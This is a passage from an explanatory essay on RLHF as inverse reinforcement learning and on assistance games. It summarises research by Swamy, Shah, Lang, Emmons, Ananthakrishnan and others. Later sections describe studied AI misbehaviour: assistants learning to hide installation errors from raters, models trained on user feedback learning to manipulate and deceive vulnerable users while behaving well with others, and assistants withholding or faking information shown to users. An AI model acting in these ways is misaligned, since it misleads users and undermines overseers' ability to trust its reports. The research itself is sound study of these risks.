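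They looked for the reason in a summarisation task with Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained one policy directly on human comparisons with DPO. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both policies had the same starting model, optimiser and optimiser settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with the reward model led by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead stayed roughly constant when they used less human data.

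Several explanations for the gap failed. Extra training steps could not account for it, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. The remaining explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Training finds a simple reward function from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while DPO searches among all policies.

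If this account is right, the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and using a reward model added about one point. In the second, they scored summaries by counting the words they shared, in order, with a reference text. Judging those summaries requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write a perfect summary by copying it out. The reward model added nothing in that case.

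Swamy and colleagues trace the idea to Ng and Russell's argument for IRL, that the reward function is often simpler than the behaviour it produces. If they are right, RLHF works partly for the reason IRL was supposed to work. The evidence comes from small models, mostly on one task, and they claim only that this hypothesis has the least evidence against it. The evidence still seems to me to support a link between the two fields more strongly than the shared formula does, because it concerns what happens without the reward model.

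### When 60% of raters prefer short answers

Suppose raters compare a short and a long answer that are otherwise equally good, and 60% of them pick the short one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(gap) = 0.6, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that only maximises this reward gives everyone short answers, and would do so even if the split were 51 to 49.

The penalty for leaving the reference model softens this. If the reference model writes short answers half the time and β is 1, the formula for the best policy gives short answers 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it gives them 98% of the time. Assume that users are split like the raters and that each of them firmly wants one length:

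| Policy | Short answers | Users who get the length they want |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy with β = 1 | 60% | 52% |
| Best policy with β = 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| Maximises the reward alone | 100% | 60% |
| Knows what each user wants | 60% | 100% |

The β = 1 policy reproduces the raters' split exactly and does worst, because it hands out lengths without regard to who is asking.

The problem here is the human model. Bradley-Terry describes one person whose choices are noisy, so a gap of 0.41 means that she hardly cares. The same clicks can come from a crowd of people who all care a great deal but disagree. Once the engineers have pooled the data and dropped the raters' names, no one can tell these two cases apart from the data. Swamy and colleagues concede in a footnote that Bradley-Terry is not a reasonable assumption for data from many raters, though they use it for most of their analysis.

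Sometimes no reward function fits the combined preferences of several raters. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers equal reward, although none of the raters considers them equal.

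Pooling does less damage than the table suggests when the prompt reveals the user's preferences. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that people who write "briefly" want short answers. It averages across users on whatever the prompt doesn't specify. Researchers have also tried to preserve the disagreement between users. Sun and van der Schaar describe reward models with a separate variable for each user, and a method by Luo and colleagues that splits the reward into several components along the main directions in which people's choices vary. The first component follows the majority, and the others capture more particular tastes. Applying this method to a particular user still requires working out which components matter to them.

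A second omission is that RLHF usually keeps a single best-fit reward function and doesn't record how many others would have fitted nearly as well. The comparisons provide little evidence about answers unlike any that raters saw, but the reward model scores those too, and reinforcement learning tends to find the ones with high scores. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that optimising too hard against a learned reward model eventually leads to worse results on the true objective. Some researchers therefore represent uncertainty about the reward, using ensembles of reward models or inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function only as evidence of what its designer meant.

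Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, follow Ramachandran and Amir in learning a distribution over rewards. Their network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each point in a text, whereas a standard reward model outputs one number for the finished answer. They report better results than Bradley-Terry reward models and DPO. However, their distribution describes which rewards could explain the training data, not what a particular user is likely to want.

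Finally, the rater only supplies labels. She has no reason to teach the model anything more, and if an answer misleads her, the model learns from her mistaken label. Active learning comes closest to a conversation, because an algorithm selects the pairs of answers whose labels would improve the reward model most. But these questions go to contractors before the model is released.

None of this disqualifies RLHF as IRL. Ng and Russell's algorithms also return a single reward function, and Ziebart and colleagues pooled the trips of taxi drivers who weren't trying to teach anyone. RLHF lacks what Russell later added to IRL, especially lasting uncertainty about the reward and a person who takes part.

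### Inferring rewards from example answers

A few groups have applied IRL in the narrower sense, learning a reward function from example answers without comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, observe that SFT makes a model spread its probability over everything the expert might say. They wanted the model to concentrate its probability on answers the expert would be likely to give. One established way to do this is to train a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D that a text came from the expert, and use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

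Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-4 as the expert and trained far smaller models, so a discriminator could tell their text apart by GPT-4's turns of phrase without learning anything about quality. They avoided this problem by leaving the expert's text out of the reward model's training data. They first fine-tuned their model on GPT-4's answers, then trained the reward model to tell the fine-tuned model's output from the original model's. Both kinds of text come from nearly the same model, so they should differ mostly in what fine-tuning improved.

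They tested it on two sets of prompts from Anthropic, one about harmlessness, with GPT-2, and one about helpfulness, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The reward model picked the best of many sampled answers, and GPT-4 judged the outcome:

| IRL reward model compared with | Task | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model without selection | Harmlessness | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| SFT model without selection | Helpfulness | 93% | 4% | 3% |
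| Reward model fitted to preferences | Harmlessness | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Reward model fitted to preferences | Helpfulness | 32% | 30% | 38% |

The large wins over SFT are less informative, because selecting from many answers helps with almost any sensible reward model. The comparison with the reward model trained on preferences is fairer. The IRL reward model won on one task and narrowly lost on the other, without using any human comparisons. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which may have favoured the method that learned from the demonstrations.

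Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoided the discriminator. They adapted an IRL algorithm called IQLearn so that it becomes SFT with one extra term. Alongside the policy, the model learns a value v for each partial text, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. The training objective for each token is

−log π(token | text so far) + λ × (v(before) + log π(token | text so far) − γ v(after))².

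With λ = 0, this is ordinary SFT. A larger λ pushes the model to make each token's probability consistent with how the token changes the text's value, so training accounts for what comes later.

They tried it on summarisation, school maths problems and English-to-German translation, using T5 and PaLM 2 models that are now old and were small for their time. Compared with SFT, it improved quality slightly and the variety of answers more. On translation, the gain reached 2.16 points of BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Each update took 4% to 44% longer, depending on the size of the T5 model. A rival IRL method that does use a discriminator was hard to keep stable, especially on PaLM 2.

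Wulfmeier and colleagues' results also weaken one of the usual arguments for IRL. In robotics, an imitator that drifts off the expert's path has no examples of how to get back, and practice helps it learn to recover. Practice added little to the quality of their text models. They suggest this is because a model writing text can only append, so it cannot return to its state before a mistake. In a toy maze, practice raised the success rate by over 11% when the agent could go back, and made no clear difference when it couldn't. Models that reason at length can write that the last step was wrong and try again, so this argument for IRL may apply better to them than to T5.

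The newest work applies inverse reinforcement learning to reasoning. Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers needs problems that a program can mark, which rules out much expert work. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward for the steps of a solution from experts' written reasoning, whereas SFT would copy that reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) needs only the experts' questions and answers. It trains a policy that reasons before it answers, and a critic that also reasons and tries to tell the policy's answer from the expert's. The policy earns reward for answers that the critic can't easily distinguish from the expert's. The problem Sun and van der Schaar describe can arise here too, since a critic can succeed by relying on style, and the policy would then learn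 to imitate the expert's style.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer trains its released models this way. Wulfmeier and colleagues worked at Google, though they report experiments and make no claim about its products. But they cite work that scaled IRL for Google Maps, so the method has been applied to a very large system in the same field where Ziebart and colleagues tried it.

### How much has been taken up

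Fitting a reward model to human preferences is literally inverse reinforcement learning, because it means finding the reward function that best explains human choices under a Boltzmann-rational model of the human. Applying the same description to a finished policy is much less informative, because every policy is optimal for some reward function.

Language model training uses IRL only when engineers fit a reward model to human comparisons. They maximise an IRL objective at that stage, whether or not they think of it as one. Learning rewards from demonstrations is still a research topic, and when an automatic checker supplies the reward, engineers don't infer it from people.

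For behaviour, the answer depends on which goal one has in mind. IRL's early advocates wanted machines that could do well in situations nobody had demonstrated, and Swamy and colleagues' experiments suggest that a separate reward model helps with that. Another goal is to adapt to the user, as Maya's robot did when it watched her and revised its estimate of what she wanted. Preference training learns from raters before release, and its objective does not require the finished assistant to infer what Maya wants.

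## What an assistance game is and what it adds

In an assistance game, the machine's payoff depends on the user's preferences, which it cannot observe, so inferring them is part of getting a high payoff.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game for two players, a human (H) and a machine (M). It consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴹ, the actions open to the human and to the machine
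- T, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given state and pair of actions
- Θ, the possible goals, each written as a set of reward parameters θ
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ), a single reward function whose value depends on θ
- P₀, a prior, meaning the starting probabilities of each state and each θ
- γ, the discount rate

Chance draws a starting state and a θ from a prior that both players know. θ stays the same for the whole game, and only the human sees it. At every step both players see the state, choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. In Maya's kitchen, θ might record whether this is a coffee morning or a tea morning. Her actions include talking and reaching for the grinder, and in one well-known version she can also switch the machine off.

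If πᴴ and πᴹ are the two policies, the joint return is

J(πᴴ, πᴹ) = E[ sum over t of γᵗ × R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴹₜ; θ) ],

where E is the average over everything that chance decides, including θ. The human's policy takes θ as an input and the machine's does not.

There are two ways to maximise J. An *optimal policy pair* is the best choice of both policies together. The two players could achieve it if they agreed on their policies before Maya knew which drink she wanted. A *best response*, which Laidlaw and colleagues use, holds πᴴ fixed and picks the πᴹ that maximises J. An engineer controls only the machine, so in practice he has to choose a best response to a guess at Maya's policy.

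The definition also assumes that Maya knows θ, but someone choosing between two unfamiliar coffees doesn't. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who is still learning which option gives the most reward. In simulations, a machine with the right model of how the person learns improved the results for most kinds of learner. A machine that assumed the person already knew what she wanted, and chose it with some random error, could leave her worse off than having no machine.

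### Turning the game into a decision problem

Suppose the engineer settles on a human model, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). Maya is then no longer a player whose strategy is open. Her actions become events whose probabilities depend on something hidden, like symptoms of an illness. What remains is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters and must act on a belief about it. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, outlines the conversion in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. It goes roughly like this:

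1. Add θ to the state, as a part that the machine cannot see.
2. Add the human model to the rule for what happens next.
3. After each human action, update the belief over goals: new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).
4. Choose the actions with the highest expected return, taking into account what later observations will reveal.

The third step is Bayesian IRL, applied one action at a time. It raised the robot's probability of coffee from 50% to 90% when Maya took down the grinder. The fourth step goes beyond IRL, because the machine plans around information it does not have yet.

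Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a POMDP in another way. They imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see and gives each of them a rule. Maya's rule gives an action for each θ she might have. This reduction yields the optimal pair of rules rather than a best response. They also use it to prove that the machine needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ, however long the game has lasted. But nobody can program Maya, and they call it "clearly infeasible" to make both actors follow a set policy. Either version is hard to compute, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) described the problem of computing and learning such policies as unexplored.

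### Why the person would teach

An assistance game reduces to IRL when we model the person as acting as if she were alone. The machine's best response is then to infer a belief about θ from her actions and maximise the reward function averaged over that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she can often do better by acting differently.

In their example, a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at the start any θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

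Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she acts as she would alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can conclude only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn. But a person acting alone would have a reason to do that only at θ = 0.5, so the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

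Repeating the comparison for every θ shows that she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that knows she does this still has no reason to change its responses. The IRL robot's assumption that she acts as if alone therefore gives her a reason to act differently.

The example also shows that helping someone is different from adopting her goal. R counts the supplies that the person owns, and the robot can use abilities she lacks to increase them, whereas copying her move would produce only two staples.

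Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one program demonstrated a route across a grid and a robot used Ziebart and colleagues' method to infer which areas were valuable. An efficient demonstrator went directly to the best spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited the other good area. Across 500 random reward functions at each of two levels of difficulty, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations than after the efficient ones. It learned most when it modeled the demonstrator as moderately noisy. It learned nothing when it modeled the demonstrations as pure noise, and it learned less when it assumed a perfect demonstrator because too many goals would have led to the same route.

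Neural networks can also develop teaching behaviour on their own. In *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), one network was told which objects were good, another was not, and they trained together on a shared reward. An informed network working alone earned 5.99 points out of an expected maximum of 10 and took about 29 actions. With the helper, the informed network took about 4 actions and the pair earned 9.29 points. The informed network collected the first object if that object was good, stood still if it was bad, and left the rest to the helper. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) reports a similar division of labour, with the assistant earning nearly all of the joint reward by the end of training.

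The meaning of standing still is easy to guess, but two networks that train together can settle on any signal that works for them. The definition of an assistance game does not favour signals that a newcomer would understand.

### Making the crust before asking

Shah and colleagues made the broader case for the framework in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). As Shah explains on TalkRL, they compare two designs. In "reward learning", which includes IRL, one module estimates what the person wants and a second module acts on that estimate. In "assistance", a single module does both, and learning about θ is one more kind of action that can help it collect reward.

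Their main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot cannot reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust. The robot should make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants, and add it.

Suppose that the three fillings are equally likely and Alice names the one she wants at the start of step 2. Making the crust takes one step and adding the filling takes another. The right pie is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the discount rate is 0.9 per step.

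| Robot | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Makes crust | Adds a random filling | | 0.30 |
| Learns first, then acts | Waits | Hears the answer, makes crust | Adds the right filling | 0.81 |
| Plans to learn along the way | Makes crust | Hears the answer, adds the right filling | | 0.90 |

The size of the gap between 0.81 and 0.90 comes from the invented numbers, but the reason for the gap is general. The best plan includes a step, "add whatever she says", that depends on an answer the robot does not have yet. A robot with separate modules for learning and acting cannot represent such a plan.

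Shah gives two other behaviours that follow from combining the modules. One is asking only relevant questions. A household robot whose sole task is to learn θ might ask Alice when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens landed, because all of these are facts about her preferences. A robot that also plans its own actions can see that the last answer will probably never affect what it does, and can put off asking until the answer becomes relevant. Whether it should ask a question depends on the value of information, meaning how much better the robot expects to do after hearing the answer than by acting now.

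The other behaviour is learning in the middle of a task. If the robot is loading the dishwasher and sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. Under standard IRL, the robot would watch an entire demonstration and help only the next time.

Shah says that a compromise, alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting, doesn't work, and that he and his colleagues included it because people often proposed it. It might succeed by luck in the pie example, since a robot that has guessed "apple" also starts with the crust. But suppose the first step is to buy fruit, and the robot has money for only one kind. Because it expects no further information, it has no reason to wait, so it buys apples.

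The advantage disappears when all communication happens before any work. Shah and colleagues prove that an assistance game with these two phases is equivalent to reward learning. So the framework can add the most on long tasks, where a person can answer questions or react to partial results while the work goes on.

Their argument is about optimal agents and doesn't cover how to build one, as Shah says explicitly. He also separates what a system does from how people train it, and says that learning from human feedback could produce a system that behaves like a good player of an assistance game. A chat assistant behaves this way when it drafts the parts of a contract that don't depend on a missing date and then asks for the date.

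### Hidden errors and flattered users

Laidlaw and colleagues make the stronger claim that assistance games resolve the incentives for deceptive behaviour found in RLHF. The definition gives this some support, because the reward depends on the state, the actions and θ, with no separate term for what the person believes or how she rates the result. If Maya wants a clean kitchen floor, a robot gets no reward for pushing the crumbs under the rug, however pleased she is.

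*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what follows when a reward model learns from raters who saw only part of what happened. In the paper's main example, an assistant runs commands on a user's computer to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and can redirect error messages so that they don't appear on the screen. A rater who sees an empty log cannot tell whether the assistant never attempted the installation or failed and hid the errors.

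Lang and colleagues assume that the rater is Boltzmann-rational about the *expected* reward, given what she believes after seeing the log. Suppose the reward is 6 for a working installation, −5 for a failed one because it breaks something, and 0 for leaving the machine alone. When the log is empty, she thinks it 90% likely that nothing happened and 10% likely that an installation failed, so the expected reward is −0.5. If she compares a failed installation whose log shows errors with one whose log is empty, she prefers the second 99% of the time, although the two are equally bad.

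Now suppose that the installation works only one time in five:

| Policy | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Try, and show any errors | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Try, and hide any errors | −2.8 | 0.8 |

RLHF picks the last row. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, it maximises how good the outcome looks whenever what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened. They also prove that if the resulting policy is worse than the best one, it must show at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy makes its results look better than they are, as in the table. *Overjustification* means that it gives up real value to make a good impression. In their second example, the assistant clutters its output with verbose logs.

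The installation figures above are invented and the example is deliberately tiny, but Lang and colleagues confirmed both problems in small experiments. How much this matters for a real product depends on how often raters miss something important, which will probably happen more as assistants take longer runs of actions that raters don't see.

The result also limits the claim for assistance games, because Lang and colleagues treat RLHF as a special case of assistance. They attribute the error to the model of the human, which in standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. If a machine in an assistance game made the same assumption and was unsure how much Maya minds a failed installation, it could interpret her clicks in the same way and conclude that she doesn't mind it much when the log is empty. A shared reward removes the machine's incentive to deceive Maya about a goal it already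 understands, but it doesn't stop the machine from learning the wrong goal from her feedback when she has missed the errors.

The natural fix is to model what the rater could see. Lang and colleagues find that this sometimes recovers her preferences up to a harmless constant. In other realistic cases, many reward functions remain possible, and choosing the wrong one can be arbitrarily bad. If the rater knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear, because she would know that an empty log from the assistant in the last row means a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

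Companies have an interest in training language models on feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, in addition to ratings from paid contractors. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

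Targeting of this kind is easy to miss. An auditor who reads 50 conversations chosen at random from such a population has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user at all. The experiment shows that models will learn such tactics in training if the tactics earn reward, but because the users were simulated, it cannot show how many real people would respond to them. These models also inferred something about the individual user, which an assistance game is supposed to encourage, but they used it to raise the rating.

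### When a perfect assistant hides things

An assistant that shares Maya's reward exactly, and has no rating to maximize, might still have reasons to keep information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld, Russell and a colleague, 2024) shows when this happens.

They extend the definition so that neither player needs to see the whole state. Each player has a set of possible observations, and a new rule gives the probability of each pair of observations, depending on the state and both actions. An action by the assistant *interferes* with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effects on the state and the same immediate reward but given her a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone who has it could produce the other by blurring it, without knowing the state, but could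 not do the reverse.

Their first example supports the framework. An assistant is about to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user will then decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. In Lang and colleagues' example, RLHF taught the assistant to do the opposite. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with the user's observations if it knows nothing she doesn't and both play optimally.

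When the assistant does know more than the user, it can use interference to pass that knowledge on. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available CUDA versions. The assistant can see which ones are compatible with her other software, but she can't. It can only remove versions from the list. If one of the four available versions is compatible, she has a one in four chance of picking it from the full list, and is certain to pick it if the assistant removes the other three. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant removes at least one version.

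This withholds information if she knows only that some versions are missing, because she then learns less from the short list than from the full one. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list. Emmons and colleagues prove that when they judge the assistant's whole policy, assuming she knows it, some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference. The assistant also has no need to hide anything if it can tell her which version to install without effort, delay or risk of misunderstanding. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because reading takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

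A less comfortable case involves a user who picks whatever she likes best at the moment, without trying to signal anything by her choice. She is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both built around ordinary processors. She has a weak preference between processor brands and a strong preference, unknown to the assistant, between ordinary processors and graphics chips. The assistant will later have to make that more important choice for her. Its best response is to make one of the two computers look as if it had graphics chips and see which one she picks.

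Emmons and colleagues avoid calling that "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still assign correct probabilities to what is really there, but few users know their assistant's policy, and most people would call it a trick. The game also has an optimal solution without the trick, in which she picks the first computer to mean "I like graphics chips" and the second to mean "I don't". This works only if both sides have agreed on it, as with the signals that two networks might invent in training, and Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible. If both sides can talk freely, she can state her preference and the assistant doesn't need to fake anything. Emmons and colleagues still take the case seriously because asking her every time would be a nuisance when there are many decisions to make.

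Free communication doesn't remove an assistant's reason to hide information when that reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual says which is better and by how much. A short summary says only which is better, so the better setting is worth 4 on average. If the user is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, then after reading the summary she chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. After reading the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time if the better setting is worth 7 but only 73% of the time if it is worth 1, for an expected value of 3.86. The assistant therefore does better by showing her the summary, even though it has no private information.

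The result comes from the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when the difference between their options is small. Emmons and colleagues suggest that long manuals are easier to misread, which is true, but the calculation doesn't include length. A different model of human behavior could reverse the result, so an assistant that hides information on this basis relies heavily on its theory of how people make mistakes.

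They also built a model game in which a user picks one of several products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, one that the user sees and another that the assistant sees for some products. The assistant can hide a product when the number it sees is low, but then the user can't use her own number to judge that product. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products. An assistant that reads 200 search results and shows its user five is in a similar position, and she can't tell from the list whether it chose those five to help her or to earn a good rating.

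## Why assistance games were not used to train language models

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the definition of an assistance game was six years old, and people at the large laboratories knew about it. Shah, who had made the case for the framework in 2020, worked at DeepMind. Yet no large developer seems to have said publicly why it trained its assistants another way. The explanations come mostly from people who worked on assistance games, and two others are inferences from a developer's remarks about something else.

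### Too many goals and too many replies

A machine in an assistance game must act on a belief over possible human goals, so its problem is a POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues cite work from 1987 and 2003 for the claim that POMDPs are computationally intractable. They say researchers dismissed larger assistance games because of this intractability and because the games require an accurate model of the human.

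A plan in an assistance game needs a branch for everything the person might do next, so if Maya has ten possible replies at each turn, a plan for ten turns has ten billion branches. The machine also needs a probability for every possible goal. If a goal consists of 50 yes-or-no preferences, there are about 10¹⁵ possible goals.

But "intractable" here describes the worst case. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, so engineers settle for good ones. They could likewise settle for good rather than optimal play in an assistance game, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with AssistanceZero in a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

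Nobody had an efficient method with a guarantee until July 2026, when Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, presented one in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They study a simplified game that lasts for many rounds. In each round, Maya privately learns what she wants and takes one action. The assistant sees her action, but not what she wants, and responds with one action. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight. One rule sets Maya's action for each thing she might want, and the other sets the assistant's response to each of her actions.

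Even this game has far too many pairs of rules to try one by one. With 20 wants, 20 human actions and 20 responses, there are 20⁴⁰ pairs, or about 10⁵².

Suppose that Maya has a remote control with two buttons, and on any given day she is equally likely to want coffee, tea, cocoa, milk, juice or water. The robot can bring one of three trays, and the reward is 1 if her drink is on it:

- coffee, tea and cocoa
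- milk, juice and water
- tea, cocoa, milk and juice

They have to settle which tray each button means. The best choice is the two small trays, which together hold every drink. A quick method that starts with the fullest tray picks the third one. Either small tray then adds only one new drink, so Maya gets what she wants five times in six. Checking every combination is easy with three trays, but with 100 trays and 20 buttons there are about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations.

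The quick method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Whatever it has chosen so far, some tray will add at least 1/k of the drinks still missing compared with the best possible choice, where k is the number of buttons. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of it is left. This fraction is a quarter for two buttons and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as k grows.

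Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this figure also applies to assistance games. Their algorithms are more elaborate than the quick method, but in the long run they earn at least 63% of what the best pair of rules would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains those that a fast algorithm can solve using random numbers. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. The proof turns any tray puzzle into an assistance game in which Maya's actions only send signals. An algorithm that always beat 63% in the game would therefore also beat it in the puzzle, which a 1998 result shows is NP-hard. This limit applies to the hardest games, and much better play may be possible in easier ones.

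Maya and the assistant each run their own algorithm. Hers uses everything she has wanted so far to work out rules for both players, and she follows her half. It is designed to change those rules rarely. The assistant keeps a separate record of rewards for each action she might take. When she presses the left button, it checks the record for that button, picks a tray that has tended to earn high rewards, and records the result. It keeps trying every tray occasionally, so it can adapt when her rule changes.

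They must play about 16 times as many rounds to halve the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between their average reward and the 63% mark. About four times as many rounds are enough if they agree beforehand on a code in which a series of button presses specifies a complete new rule for the assistant.

The guarantee also requires that what Maya wants in one round doesn't depend on what happened in earlier ones. Suppose there are three drinks and two buttons, and an adversary chooses which drink Maya wants each round after watching all earlier rounds. Some fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would have gotten her the right drink at least two thirds of the time, but the adversary can hold the learners to about half, however long they play. Real users also change their requests in response to the last answer, though they aren't adversaries.

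None of this is much use yet to a company training a chatbot. "Efficient" means that the running time grows moderately with the number of possible actions, but a chatbot with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word messages. Real users won't follow the algorithm prescribed for the human. The assistant also sees the true reward after each round, whereas a thumbs-up is only a user's report of it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions about a single goal as an open problem, and these are where Shah and colleagues found that assistance games have the most to add.

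The computation required probably discouraged academics from trying larger games. It seems to me a weak explanation for what the companies did, because they had more computing power than anyone and were used to methods without guarantees. The 63% limit can't have discouraged them in 2022, because it wasn't proved until 2026.

### Nobody writes the learned program

Shah's own objection is about how deep learning works. In comments from around 2022, he called assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He was comparing them to coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal, in English, that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Neither idea tells an engineer how to build the machine. His argument goes roughly like this:

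1. Deep learning is a search over programs. Training adjusts a network until it scores well, and the intelligent thing is the program that the search finds, not the search itself.
2. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program must itself hold a belief over what people want and narrow it down by observing them.
3. Training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs, and many different programs do the same thing there.
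4. Some of those programs hold a belief over goals and some don't, and nobody knows how to make sure that training finds one that does.

Two assistants might both ask Maya "beans or ground?" when she orders coffee. The first has a belief over her goals, and asks because she could want either and a question is less trouble than a wrong delivery. The second has learned to ask whenever an order mentions coffee. Nothing in training distinguishes them. If Maya then mentions that her grinder has broken, the first assistant orders ground coffee, while the second still asks.

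The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues happen to illustrate the same point. Their assistant obtains its guaranteed share of the reward using only score sheets, and it never forms a belief about what Maya wants.

I think the argument is correct, but the third premise is true of every way of training a network, including RLHF. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the same difficulty to the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023. He wanted to distinguish a system that truly tries to help from one that only pretends to while people are looking, and noted that the two look identical during that time. So the problem gives a company no reason to prefer RLHF to assistance games, but it does give a safety researcher who expects deep learning to succeed a reason to work on something else. Shah says this is his position. He would be "pretty excited" about assistance games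 if very capable AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search, as Russell was still predicting in 2022.

If the training games included broken grinders, the habit would lose reward and training would tend to remove it. More varied games would remove more of these shortcuts, although an engineer can never be sure that none remain.

Shah also had a more practical reason. The assistance algorithms he had in mind need an explicit probability distribution over a very large space of reward functions. There were no great techniques for that, and he expected human-level AI to arrive before anyone developed them. He also worried that a slightly wrong human model might produce a slightly wrong reward function, which might then lead to catastrophe. He wasn't sure it would, since people give a great deal of evidence that they don't want to die, and he said that if this worry were the only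 objection, he would still want a large fraction of the field to pursue assistance games.

By 2023, some people were citing Shah as evidence that assistance games were mostly irrelevant to deep learning, and he objected. He argued that assistance games address what an AI system should do, while deep learning addresses how to make it do that, so engineers can use deep learning to solve an assistance game, as he and colleagues at Berkeley had done. He thought the question of how was more urgent. He added that ChatGPT and its competitors had turned out very like the assistants the framework describes, but he doubted that the research had done much to cause this.

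### What a model learns by reading

Before anyone asks a language model for help, it has been trained on an enormous amount of text about human behaviour. That text contains plenty of evidence about what people want, such as that people who order coffee want it hot and not spilled on them. If pretraining supplies most of what the assistant was supposed to infer about human preferences, a separate inference step can look unnecessary.

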